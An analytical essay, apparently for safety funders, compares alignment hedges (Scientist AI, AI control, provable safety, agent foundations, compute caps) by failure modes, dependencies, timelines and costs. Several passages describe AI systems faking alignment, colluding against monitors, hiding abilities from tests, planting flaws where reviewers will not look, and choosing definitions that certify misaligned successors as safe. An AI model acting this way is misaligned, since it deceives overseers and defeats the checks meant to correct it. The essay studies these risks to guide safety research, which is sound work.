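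Gwern's argument also raises doubts about whether a system that never acts can be as capable as one that does. Bengio and colleagues answer that the overall system can search databases, run programs and carry out experiments, as long as separate, auditable code directs this work. The predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative and whether it might hurt anyone. It can also learn from records of what other agents did. Bengio expects it to be more capable than current models because it would reason about causes and keep its explanations consistent, but LawZero has not yet shown this. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor on feedback from its own actions.

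### Turning the predictor into an agent

LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. In *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on wider safety systems, the predictor works alongside independent verification and operational controls. This is a form of AI control in which the monitor should have no goals that would lead it to help a misaligned agent. Bengio admits that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent that is clever enough and determined to get past it, so this use, much like other control methods, works only up to some level of agent capability.

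The longer-term plan is to build an agent from the predictor itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier presentations had focused too much on non-agentic AI, when people are demanding and building agents. A scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action with a high probability.

An agent that searches for the best action can end up choosing a harmful one that the guardrail approved by mistake. Suppose the agent considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. Ten harmful plans would get through. If breaking a rule made those plans more effective, the agent might well choose one of them, even though nearly all the approved plans were safe.

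Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and judge harm, and training both abilities together. The network would also estimate how reliable its judgements are, and training would discourage the agent from choosing actions whose risks were uncertain. This should help when the network rates a doubtful judgement as unreliable, but much less when it rates a mistaken one as reliable.

Bengio said in the interview that the same kind of mathematics could give the agent a similar guarantee. The July 2026 paper does not prove this. It does not cover agents built on the predictor, which LawZero describes as current research.

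The agent would still serve part of the hedge's original purpose. People could inspect its goals, which would be written down instead of hidden in a network that had learned to imitate people and seek approval. If the predictor remained honest, people could also ask it what a plan would do and get a truthful answer. This would be an advantage over current agents if alignment had failed without anyone noticing.

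But an agent has to choose its outputs for their effects on the world, and the hedge began with the idea that no part of the system would do that. An agent would also need a much better definition of harm, because in looking for the most effective plan it would search for ways around the definition, even if it did not aim to cause harm. The predictor alone does not search for ways around the definition, so it does not need one that can withstand optimisation. Bengio and colleagues write that such a definition would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

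A funder should therefore estimate *q* separately for the predictor and for the agent. The safety argument for the predictor is stronger, but the predictor would not stop other developers from building dangerous agents. The agent might replace those dangerous agents if it were equally useful, but so far the argument for its safety relies on a theorem that is not about the agent.

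## Which dependencies the hedges share with training and interpretability

People who agree that hedges are worth funding disagree about how independent each one is. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined which alignment techniques tend to fail under the same conditions, but left out four of the five hedges.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai analysed seven techniques. The first two are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the feedback comes from a model applying written principles instead of from people. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one a human judge prefers. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, a new AI learns to reproduce the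 combined result, and the cycle repeats. Representation engineering, an interpretability technique, finds the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and strengthens or weakens it. The last technique is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

Dung and Mai asked whether each technique has a real chance of failing under these conditions:

- **Safety tax:** developers cannot or will not pay much for safety.
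- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people who use one to check another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
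- **Bad generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

They ran no experiments and scored each pair by reasoning from published work. RLHF, for example, is safe from collusion because its feedback comes from many people and no other AI. It is prone to failure at extreme capability because people cannot reward true statements that they are unable to assess. The published scores are as follows, with a dash where the technique is not prone to the failure:

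| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| RLAIF | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| AI debate | Unclear | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
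| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | – | – | – | – | Prone |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit into the usual sequence of pretraining and feedback training, which makes them cheap but also gives them the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have all five of RLHF's failure modes, plus collusion. A developer who used all three methods would have little more protection against these failures than one who used RLHF alone.

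Scientist AI comes closest to what a funder would want in a hedge. In the table, it avoids four of RLHF's five failure modes, and only its status on capability jumps is unclear. Dung and Mai reason that a system without goals has no motive to deceive, and that it cannot generalise badly from alignment training if it has none. The only definite failure mode the table lists for it is the safety tax. They expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong reasons to use something else. They suggest that publicly funded projects could tolerate the tax more easily.

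The techniques that are easiest to combine also tend to have the most in common. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and interpretability work well together in today's training. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of training. Dung and Mai therefore see value in keeping alternative methods in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes recognisable. This would help only if the failure were visible, because otherwise nobody would know to switch methods.

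### How far the scores can be trusted

The table does not always match the surrounding text, and the preprint and the published version have the same inconsistencies. The table rates Scientist AI as unclear on capability jumps, but the text concludes that they are a failure mode for it. Goals might emerge naturally in any sufficiently capable system, and a superintelligent chatbot without goals could still manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

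According to the table, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to early deception or collusion. But the text describes both as risks among the AIs that work on the subtasks, and later lists only debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two.

The differences between the table and the text affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai name Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but representation engineering ties with iterated amplification in the table and has fewer in the text. Scientist AI still looks good in both, since it shares at most one definite failure mode with RLHF.

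They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two together would avoid almost all the failure modes. One supporting sentence implies that representation engineering is safe from bad generalisation, which contradicts the table. The table seems right, because the text explains that training on a model's internal signals may teach it to deceive more effectively. If it is, both techniques would be weak against bad generalisation, which is also a likely cause of hidden failure.

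Even a consistent table could not provide an estimate of *q*, because "prone" might mean that a technique fails 5% or 95% of the time under some condition, and some conditions are probably much more likely than others. Dung and Mai present their analysis mainly as proof that such comparisons are possible.

They leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising partly because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. They discuss proof only in a footnote, where they warn that a mathematical definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use.

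### Four dependencies of the five hedges

The table below applies similar reasoning to all five hedges. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence on each hedge, and do not come from Dung and Mai or any published study. Many could reasonably be one step higher or lower. The first row shows the empirical methods for comparison, since a hedge shares a dependency only if those methods have it too.

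| Line of work | Trained networks generalise as hoped | People can measure models reliably | The human-written specification is correct | AI labour is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and interpretability | Heavy | Heavy | Some | Heavy |
| Provable safety | Little | Little | Heavy | Heavy |
| AI control | Some | Heavy | Some | Heavy |
| Agent foundations | Some | Heavy | Heavy | Some |
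| Slowdown by compute cap | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Scientist AI | Heavy | Some | Some | Some |

The empirical methods depend on models generalising, that is, behaving in new situations as they did in training. A gatekeeper avoids this dependency because it checks each output regardless of how the model usually behaves, and a compute cap avoids it because nobody trains the dangerous model. AI control can tolerate a main model that generalises badly, but many of its monitors are trained networks, which have to recognise sabotage unlike any they have seen. A theorem about agents does not involve generalisation, but anyone applying it to a trained network must show that the network meets the theorem's assumptions in every situation.

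Scientist AI gets a worse rating here than in Dung and Mai's table. It may have no alignment training, but its predictor must generalise the factual form from proofs and program outputs to questions about harm to people. Bengio and colleagues would object that their approach turns generalisation into an optimisation problem. The predictor's target is defined for every question, so more computing power should bring the predictor closer to the right answer on all of them. But a real predictor never reaches the target, and how its remaining errors are spread over unfamiliar questions depends on how the network generalises.

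**Measurement.** Control depends heavily on measurement because developers set restrictions based on the abilities a model shows in tests. A model that hid its abilities would get restrictions that are too weak. Agent foundations is also rated heavy, because applying a theorem about concepts to an existing network requires finding those concepts inside it. A new training method with proven results would lower this rating. Scientist AI relies less on tests of the finished predictor because its safety argument is about how training works. However, only experiments could provide evidence about the quantities in its theorem.

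A gatekeeper's designers have to measure the world accurately, but nobody has to measure the model. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap only have to measure chips and computing operations. A law requiring approval before release would be rated as heavily dependent on measuring models, since its reviewers would have to test them.

MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave small models a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. They trained copies of these models as "activation oracles", which answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles consistently under-detected the fixation they had themselves, but could still detect the other one. The fixations were artificial and the models had only about a billion parameters, but a developer who builds a monitor from the model it is supposed to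 watch could have the same problem.

**Specification.** Provable safety depends most on the specification, because a proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Agent foundations has a similar problem, since a theorem about trust is useful only if its definition of trust captures what people need. Control needs some idea of what counts as suspicious, but that idea can be rough, because a monitor can flag too much and people can review what it flags. Scientist AI lets designers describe harm in ordinary language, though they still have to choose which harms to include and how much risk to allow. A compute cap needs only a number and a legal definition of what it covers, but the number can become too high as algorithms improve.

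The empirical methods also depend on specifications, since developers write principles and choose what to reward. But a model can fail to learn a good specification. If the empirical methods failed for that reason, a gatekeeper's specification would be no less likely to be correct than before. So this dependency lowers the chance that provable safety works, but reduces its independence from the empirical methods less than the fourth dependency does.

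### Proofs from an untrusted author

Developers already use AI to give feedback and audit models, and they expect it to take over much of their safety research. The technical hedges use AI too. ARIA wants it to write proofs and help with world models and specifications. Much of control's value comes from the research that the controlled AI would do. Demski uses Claude for mathematics, and LawZero needs to rewrite a huge body of text, presumably with a language model. A compute cap needs no AI labour, although technical research done during a halt might need it.

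In a hidden failure, developers would rely on this labour without knowing that the AI was misaligned. That would ruin a hedge unless people could check the work without trusting the AI that did it.

They can do this with a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in full. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Claude's motives had no bearing on whether the proof was correct.

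A misaligned AI might look for a bug in the checker. Programmers have written versions of the checker's kernel in several languages, assuming that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separately written programs can share faults, so this protection is imperfect. But a kernel is small enough for people to study closely, and any disagreement between two versions would alert them.

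AI has also made formal proofs much faster to produce. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a research page takes 20 times as long, formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours of human work, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours. This comparison overstates the speedup because it sets human working hours against elapsed time on a great deal of hardware. Even a much smaller speedup would make provable safety more practical.

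Much AI-generated mathematics still comes without such checks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results have Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without Lean code.

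The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims or assumptions. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because people had barely begun to read them. In a theory of agents built up theorem by theorem, one error could likewise invalidate several results at once.

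People cannot make up for missing proof code by reading every manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a similar experience in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Within weeks, their agents had produced so much work on optimisation theory and physical science that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. That is encouraging about honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI could put a flaw where it expected nobody to look.

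### Proving the right statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose an AI proves that its controller will keep a town's electricity shortfall below 6 MW, but the formal statement assumes that the backup always starts on time. The proof is valid, but the town could still lose power if the backup starts late.

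Mistakes of this kind are common. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-assisted Lean library for economics and computation. The most frequent problem there has been formal statements that don't match the original papers. Sometimes the formal version assumes what it was supposed to prove. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that Lean code can also compile when a central theorem depends on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

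A simple search finds the placeholders, but definitions are harder to check. Lean's reference manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only to someone who trusts that the imported libraries were written honestly. If an untrusted AI writes the libraries as well as the proof, people have to inspect the libraries too.

OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes shows that a written argument can differ from its formal version. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not faithfully translate the accompanying paper. For example, one estimate is stronger in the paper than in the code, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.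 So the formal result stands, but it does not guarantee that the written argument is correct.

OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and called the result part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, replies that the released code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description specifically excludes unless further properties are also proved. No proof checker could have settled this dispute, because the objection is to what OpenAI said it had proved.

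Careful human review can close most of this gap. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a major theorem in quantum computing theory. The researchers and an author of the original proof then audited the main statement and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's basic components, for weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions. They didn't have to check the proof itself because Lean's kernel does that.

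This is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it requires someone who already knows what the statement should say. The auditors had a published theorem to compare with, whereas no published definition of harm or of an aligned agent is widely accepted as correct. Machine-checked proofs therefore remove the need to trust the AI that finds a safety proof, but not the need to trust whoever helps write the specification and the world model.

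### Arguments that no program can check

Much of agent foundations research is deciding what to prove. A researcher might define trust between two agents, prove several theorems with the definition, and later realise that it leaves out something important, even though the theorems are true. If an AI proposed the definition, a proof checker could not verify that it was a good one, and a person might accept it because the mathematics was elegant. This is a version of Wentworth's worry about research that looks right but is wrong, and it could happen even if the AI were aligned.

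Researchers' reports suggest that AI already helps with the mathematical part. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of how people can fail to coordinate with their future selves, acknowledges substantial AI assistance with its mathematics. It is less clear how much AI helps with the conceptual part. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher suggests that how far AI can automate research depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical it is, and expects larger gains in most safety research than in their own, which is more conceptual than usual. These are individual impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI speeds up agent foundations research.

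Researchers could also use AI to look for ideas and explain them to people. *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* suggests that skilled researchers could learn the key insights this way, instead of only receiving finished theorems. If they really understood an idea, they would no longer have to trust its source. But people can feel they understand a persuasive explanation even when it is wrong, and a more capable AI would presumably write more persuasive ones.

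Agent foundations has a lower rating than provable safety for dependence on AI labour, mainly because people can still do the work themselves. If agent foundations came to rely on AI for its concepts as well as its proofs, its rating would be at least as high.

LawZero faces a similar difficulty with its training data, because a misaligned language model that rewrote the data could present a few well-chosen falsehoods as facts. People could check samples, but they would probably miss a few altered records among billions. LawZero could reduce the risk by using simple programs instead of a language model wherever possible, since a program can label a web page as a claim without understanding it.

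### When the same models work on every hedge

If several hedges depend on the same AI labour, funding all of them provides less diversification than funding the same number of independent hedges. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four technical hedges has a *q* of 12%. If they succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 40%. Now suppose that all four need trustworthy AI labour, which is available in only a quarter of the worlds where the empirical methods fail. When that labour is available, each hedge has an independent 48% chance of working, and when it isn't, none of them works. Each hedge's *q* is still 12%, but the chance that at least one works drops to 23%.

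A fifth hedge with the same dependency would raise this only to 24%. A compute cap with the same *q* of 12% would raise it to 32% if it succeeded or failed independently of the other hedges.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because a hedge would not always fail if its AI labour were untrustworthy. A proof with a simple, well-audited specification would still hold, and so would a theorem about agents that people had defined themselves. A control team could also use weaker models that it had better reason to trust. Using models from different companies might also help, although Ron and colleagues found that programs written with different companies' tools often failed on the same inputs.

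The type of failure also matters. In a visible failure, developers would know their models were untrustworthy and could recheck the models' work, though they would lose much of the models' help. In a late failure, work by earlier, trustworthy models would keep its value. A specification that people and a reliable model wrote in 2026 does not become wrong because a model trained in 2028 is misaligned, although the world it describes may change. This is a reason to start early on the work that no program can check, while people can still follow most of what the models produce. In a hidden failure of present models, starting early would not help, because later research would rely on specifications and definitions that already contained the faulty work.

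## Whether each hedge could arrive in time and be adopted

A hedge with none of the empirical methods' weaknesses can still fail if it is not ready in time or if developers refuse to use it. Evidence from late 2026 conflicts on how much time remains, and most of the hedges need the cooperation of companies that have commercial reasons to refuse.

### How fast AI is improving

The most worrying evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks working with company data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

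The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop this within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

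Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help other developers go faster. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its researchers probably didn't just confirm what they already believed.

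On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely. Under the policy, Anthropic can either observe this doubling or expect it. Anthropic relied on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and it has not published enough of its forecasts for others to judge them.

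The date of the crossing is also uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, although most relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has admitted that it once recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. A funder who waits for clear evidence of acceleration before starting a hedge will probably start late.

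Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. The difference between the two companies may be real, but the deadline for a hedge depends on the fastest developer. Surveys about when AI will outperform people in most occupations are a poor guide to that deadline, because an AI skilled at hacking and AI research could become dangerous long before it reached that point.

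One contributor to *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it will do so within five. Someone with those odds should want some hedges that work by 2028 but also keep some that need until 2040.

### Long research programmes on a short deadline

A research programme that needs 20 years is worth little if dangerous AI arrives in three. This objection applies least to AI control, which companies already use in some form, and most to agent foundations, where Alex Altair would not be surprised to need a few more years just to reach claims strong enough to test.

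Faster AI progress makes the problem worse unless it speeds up the hedge as well. Suppose that dangerous AI was six years away at the old rate of progress, and that theorists have a 5% chance of success for each year's worth of work at their old pace. If capabilities now improve twice as fast, the deadline is three years away:

| Speed of theoretical research | Work done before the deadline | Chance of success |
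|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 years' worth | 14% |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.9 years' worth | 18% |
| Twice as fast | 6 years' worth | 26% |

The theorists can keep up only if AI helps them as much as it helps the people making AI more capable, which seems doubtful. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and deciding what a definition of trust should capture is not one. Individual productivity is also a poor guide to overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured progress only doubled.

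Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replies that people need not finish the research themselves. Once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody has to tell them what to work on, and an incomplete theory would be a much better guide than none. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement of which ideas to pursue. So a few years of partial progress could be valuable even if the problem would take people decades to solve. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory.

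In reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël guesses that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, partly because it takes time away from work on present systems or policy. Another concern in the replies is that a flawed theory might do harm by committing the AI researchers to a bad idea.

Even a tenfold loss would not settle the matter for a funder who is unsure about timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering two things separately: how probable each timeline is, and how much a given effort would achieve if that timeline turned out to be right. If long-horizon research is worth 1 under long timelines and 0.1 under short ones, someone who thinks the two equally likely should value it at

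0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The research has lost a little less than half its value. At 90% confidence in short timelines, it keeps only 0.19 of its value, which is a much stronger reason to stop.

Somebody with access to capable AI also has to want the research done. Nikola Jurkovic argues that AI researchers inside a company will work on what its leaders choose, or on what the AI chooses if the leaders defer to it, so an agenda the leaders do not respect may never get any of that labour. John Wentworth disagrees, because companies sell access to nearly their best models and outsiders can direct those models themselves. Thane Ruthenis answers that companies may stop selling such access, and that a 90-day delay could mean a huge difference in ability when progress accelerates.

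Events since then support both sides. Demski uses Claude for mathematics without needing a company to endorse tiling. But Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and when Mythos 5 returned in July, only approved American organisations could use it. Outside theorists can get a lot of help from AI, though probably from models some way behind those that companies use to speed up their own work.

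### When the AI researchers are not trustworthy

Nesov's reply depends on having AIs that people can trust to do research. In most futures where such AIs exist, the empirical methods have worked, so nobody needs the hedge.

Suppose that the empirical methods succeed in 70 futures out of 100, and that AI researchers are trustworthy in all 70. In 6 of the other 30, they stay trustworthy long enough to finish the theory before a more capable and misaligned model arrives. If handing them the theory works in half the futures where they can be trusted, it works in 35 + 3 = 38 futures. But its *q* is only 3 in 30, or 10%, because the other 35 successes occur in futures where the empirical methods also succeed.

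The reply is strongest in the 6 futures where failure comes late. A model of roughly human ability could be both honest and good enough at mathematics to complete a theory that people then apply to its successors. But the faster capabilities improve, the less time there is between the first model that can do this and the first that nobody should trust.

If alignment failed visibly, people would know to use the AI only for proofs they could check, and a small number of human theorists would again have to do the conceptual work.

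The worst case is a hidden failure. A misaligned AI could complete the theory with definitions that certify its own successors as safe. No proof checker can assess that choice of definitions, and the people who handed the theory over to the AI would take the result as confirmation.

Nesov's argument suggests a partial defence, because the more definitions people settle first, the less the AI can corrupt. Another commenter on the essay recommends working out in advance how to verify an approach, so that people can hand it over more safely. If that is right, theorists who expect short timelines should spend more of their remaining time on definitions and tests a finished theory would have to pass, and less on extra theorems, which AI can supply later.

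Companies may not be careful about when they hand research over to AI. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio pleaded with them not to let untrusted AI design the next generation of models, because an AI that recognises when it is being tested might only be pretending to be aligned. Wiblin thought companies would most likely do it anyway and justify it by saying that they had the AI monitor itself and it flagged nothing.

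### Who has to act

Readiness is only half of the problem. The hedges also differ in how many organisations have to use them:

| Hedge | Position in December 2026 | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | Leading companies run early versions | Every company with a dangerous model |
| Gatekeepers with proofs | No demonstration on an important physical system | Every company with a dangerous model |
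| Verified security software | First ARIA projects under way | Owners of the systems that an AI might attack |
| Agent foundations | Theorems about idealised agents | Every company training AI beyond human ability |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Mathematical argument, no published test | Every company with a dangerous agent |
| Scientist AI in place of today's agents | Early research | All leading companies |
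| Compute cap | Draft agreement | The United States and China, then other countries with enough chips |

Verified software stands out because no AI company has to agree to it. A water utility can install a verified firewall whatever OpenAI or Anthropic decides. Since ARIA's pivot, it has also been the best-funded part of provable safety.

Most of the others protect the world only if every dangerous developer uses them. Suppose five such developers each have an 80% chance of adopting a hedge. If they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is only 33%. The probabilities would not multiply this way if a law bound all five, or if developers strongly tended to copy one another.

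A single company can still help by showing that a method works, publishing tools that make the method easier for the next company to adopt, or using a lead over its rivals to do safety research. These benefits are indirect, however, and take time.

### What companies will pay for on their own

Bengio gave Wiblin two reasons why leading companies had not tried Scientist AI. First, they did not really understand it, because the mathematics was still unpublished in April 2026. LawZero published it in July, so this reason is weaker now. Second, competition makes companies worry about short-term survival, so they put all their attention into small changes to their existing methods. Bengio thought they could afford to try a new method, but that it would also take people, new code and a kind of attention that they are unwilling to spare.

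Wiblin was sceptical of Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because if it were, companies would have a commercial reason to invest in it. But a leading company may rationally pass up a promising bet, since if it moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI and the project failed, its main competitor would pull ahead. Wiblin suggested that a company already far behind has less to lose and might take the lead if the bet paid off. Bengio found this plausible, but Wiblin could not name a company that obviously fit.

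A lagging company would be a good place to demonstrate a hedge, but the leading companies would still have the most dangerous models. The hedge would not protect anyone from those models until the leaders adopted it. Critics of Scientist AI already worry that frontier AI is advancing too fast for the method to be ready in time.

Nobody seems to have measured how large a safety tax companies will accept, but Anthropic's recent choices give a rough idea. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A company unusually willing to make sacrifices for safety has therefore unilaterally accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay its chief executive recommends for everyone.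 Amodei says the wait may grow, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is a larger sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a company's lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

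These figures suggest that companies could tolerate the delay from AI control. Redwood Research guessed that control might take 10% of a company's resources. If that slowed the company by a tenth, the company would lose about five weeks a year, slightly less than Anthropic has just given up. By the same crude conversion, Wiblin's 20% bet on Scientist AI would take about ten weeks a year, with no guarantee of a usable product. A gatekeeper that limited a company to checkable tasks would slow it far more than either.

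Competition can also spread safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators may be an example. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI had its own arrangement with Apollo Research by November. But an accord with the White House had called for similar steps, so recruitment may have had little to do with it. Evaluators also cost little compared with a new way of training models, and a practice that helps with hiring is easier to copy than one that makes the product worse.

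### How a slowdown would help the other hedges

A binding slowdown is the only hedge that helps the others both arrive in time and be adopted. It gives researchers more time, and it removes much of the competitive penalty for using a safer method, because a company that has to wait 90 days doesn't fall behind rivals under the same rule.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it well. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, show many of the problems that researchers need to understand. MIRI takes the opposite view, that governments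 should halt development well before AI becomes useful for safety research. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The extra time would not automatically go to hedges. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's four priorities for that time: better operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. The operational work includes monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a restricted environment), which would strengthen AI control. The other three priorities are the empirical methods. A slowdown on these terms would do little for agent foundations or Scientist AI unless someone else funded that research.

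The slowdown itself must still be adopted. American companies may need exemptions from antitrust law before they can agree on a common pace. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both opposed Amodei's September call. Foreign competition would also limit a purely American slowdown. Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so the United States could gain about that much time before losing its lead.

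A theoretical programme with a 5% chance of success each year and three years left has a 14% chance of succeeding. Another six to 12 months would raise that to between 16% and 19%. AI control could gain more, because Redwood Research's own illustration allows only three months to set it up, and a rule that applied to every American developer would remove their main reason for skipping it.

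## What each hedge costs and how the ranking changes with the assumptions

Some hedges have far more money than others. LawZero has been promised up to C$300 million, while parts of agent foundations research run on a few hundred thousand dollars. A funder choosing between hedges needs to know what another $10 million would add to each, which depends on how much money the hedge already has and what limits its progress.

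### Current budgets and staff

Nobody seems to have published a total for any of the five hedges, so the table gives the largest figure available for each. The staff numbers are full-time equivalents, estimated by Arb Research in 2025.

| Line of work | Money | Staff | Main payers | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, for comparison | No published total | More than 500 | AI companies | Already standard practice |
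| Provable safety | £59 million for ARIA's programme, 2024 to 2027 | 10–100 | British government | £20 million call for verified security software |
| AI control | More than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years (September 2026) | 5–50 | Coefficient Giving, AI companies, UK AISI | No published price |
| Agent foundations | No published total | 1–10 on tiling, 1–10 on natural abstractions, 3 on Kosoy's agenda | Small grants and donations | Salaries for more researchers |
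| Slowdown | $7.7 million spent by MIRI in 2025 | No estimate | Individual donors and foundations | MIRI budget of about $8 million for 2026, possibly over $10 million |
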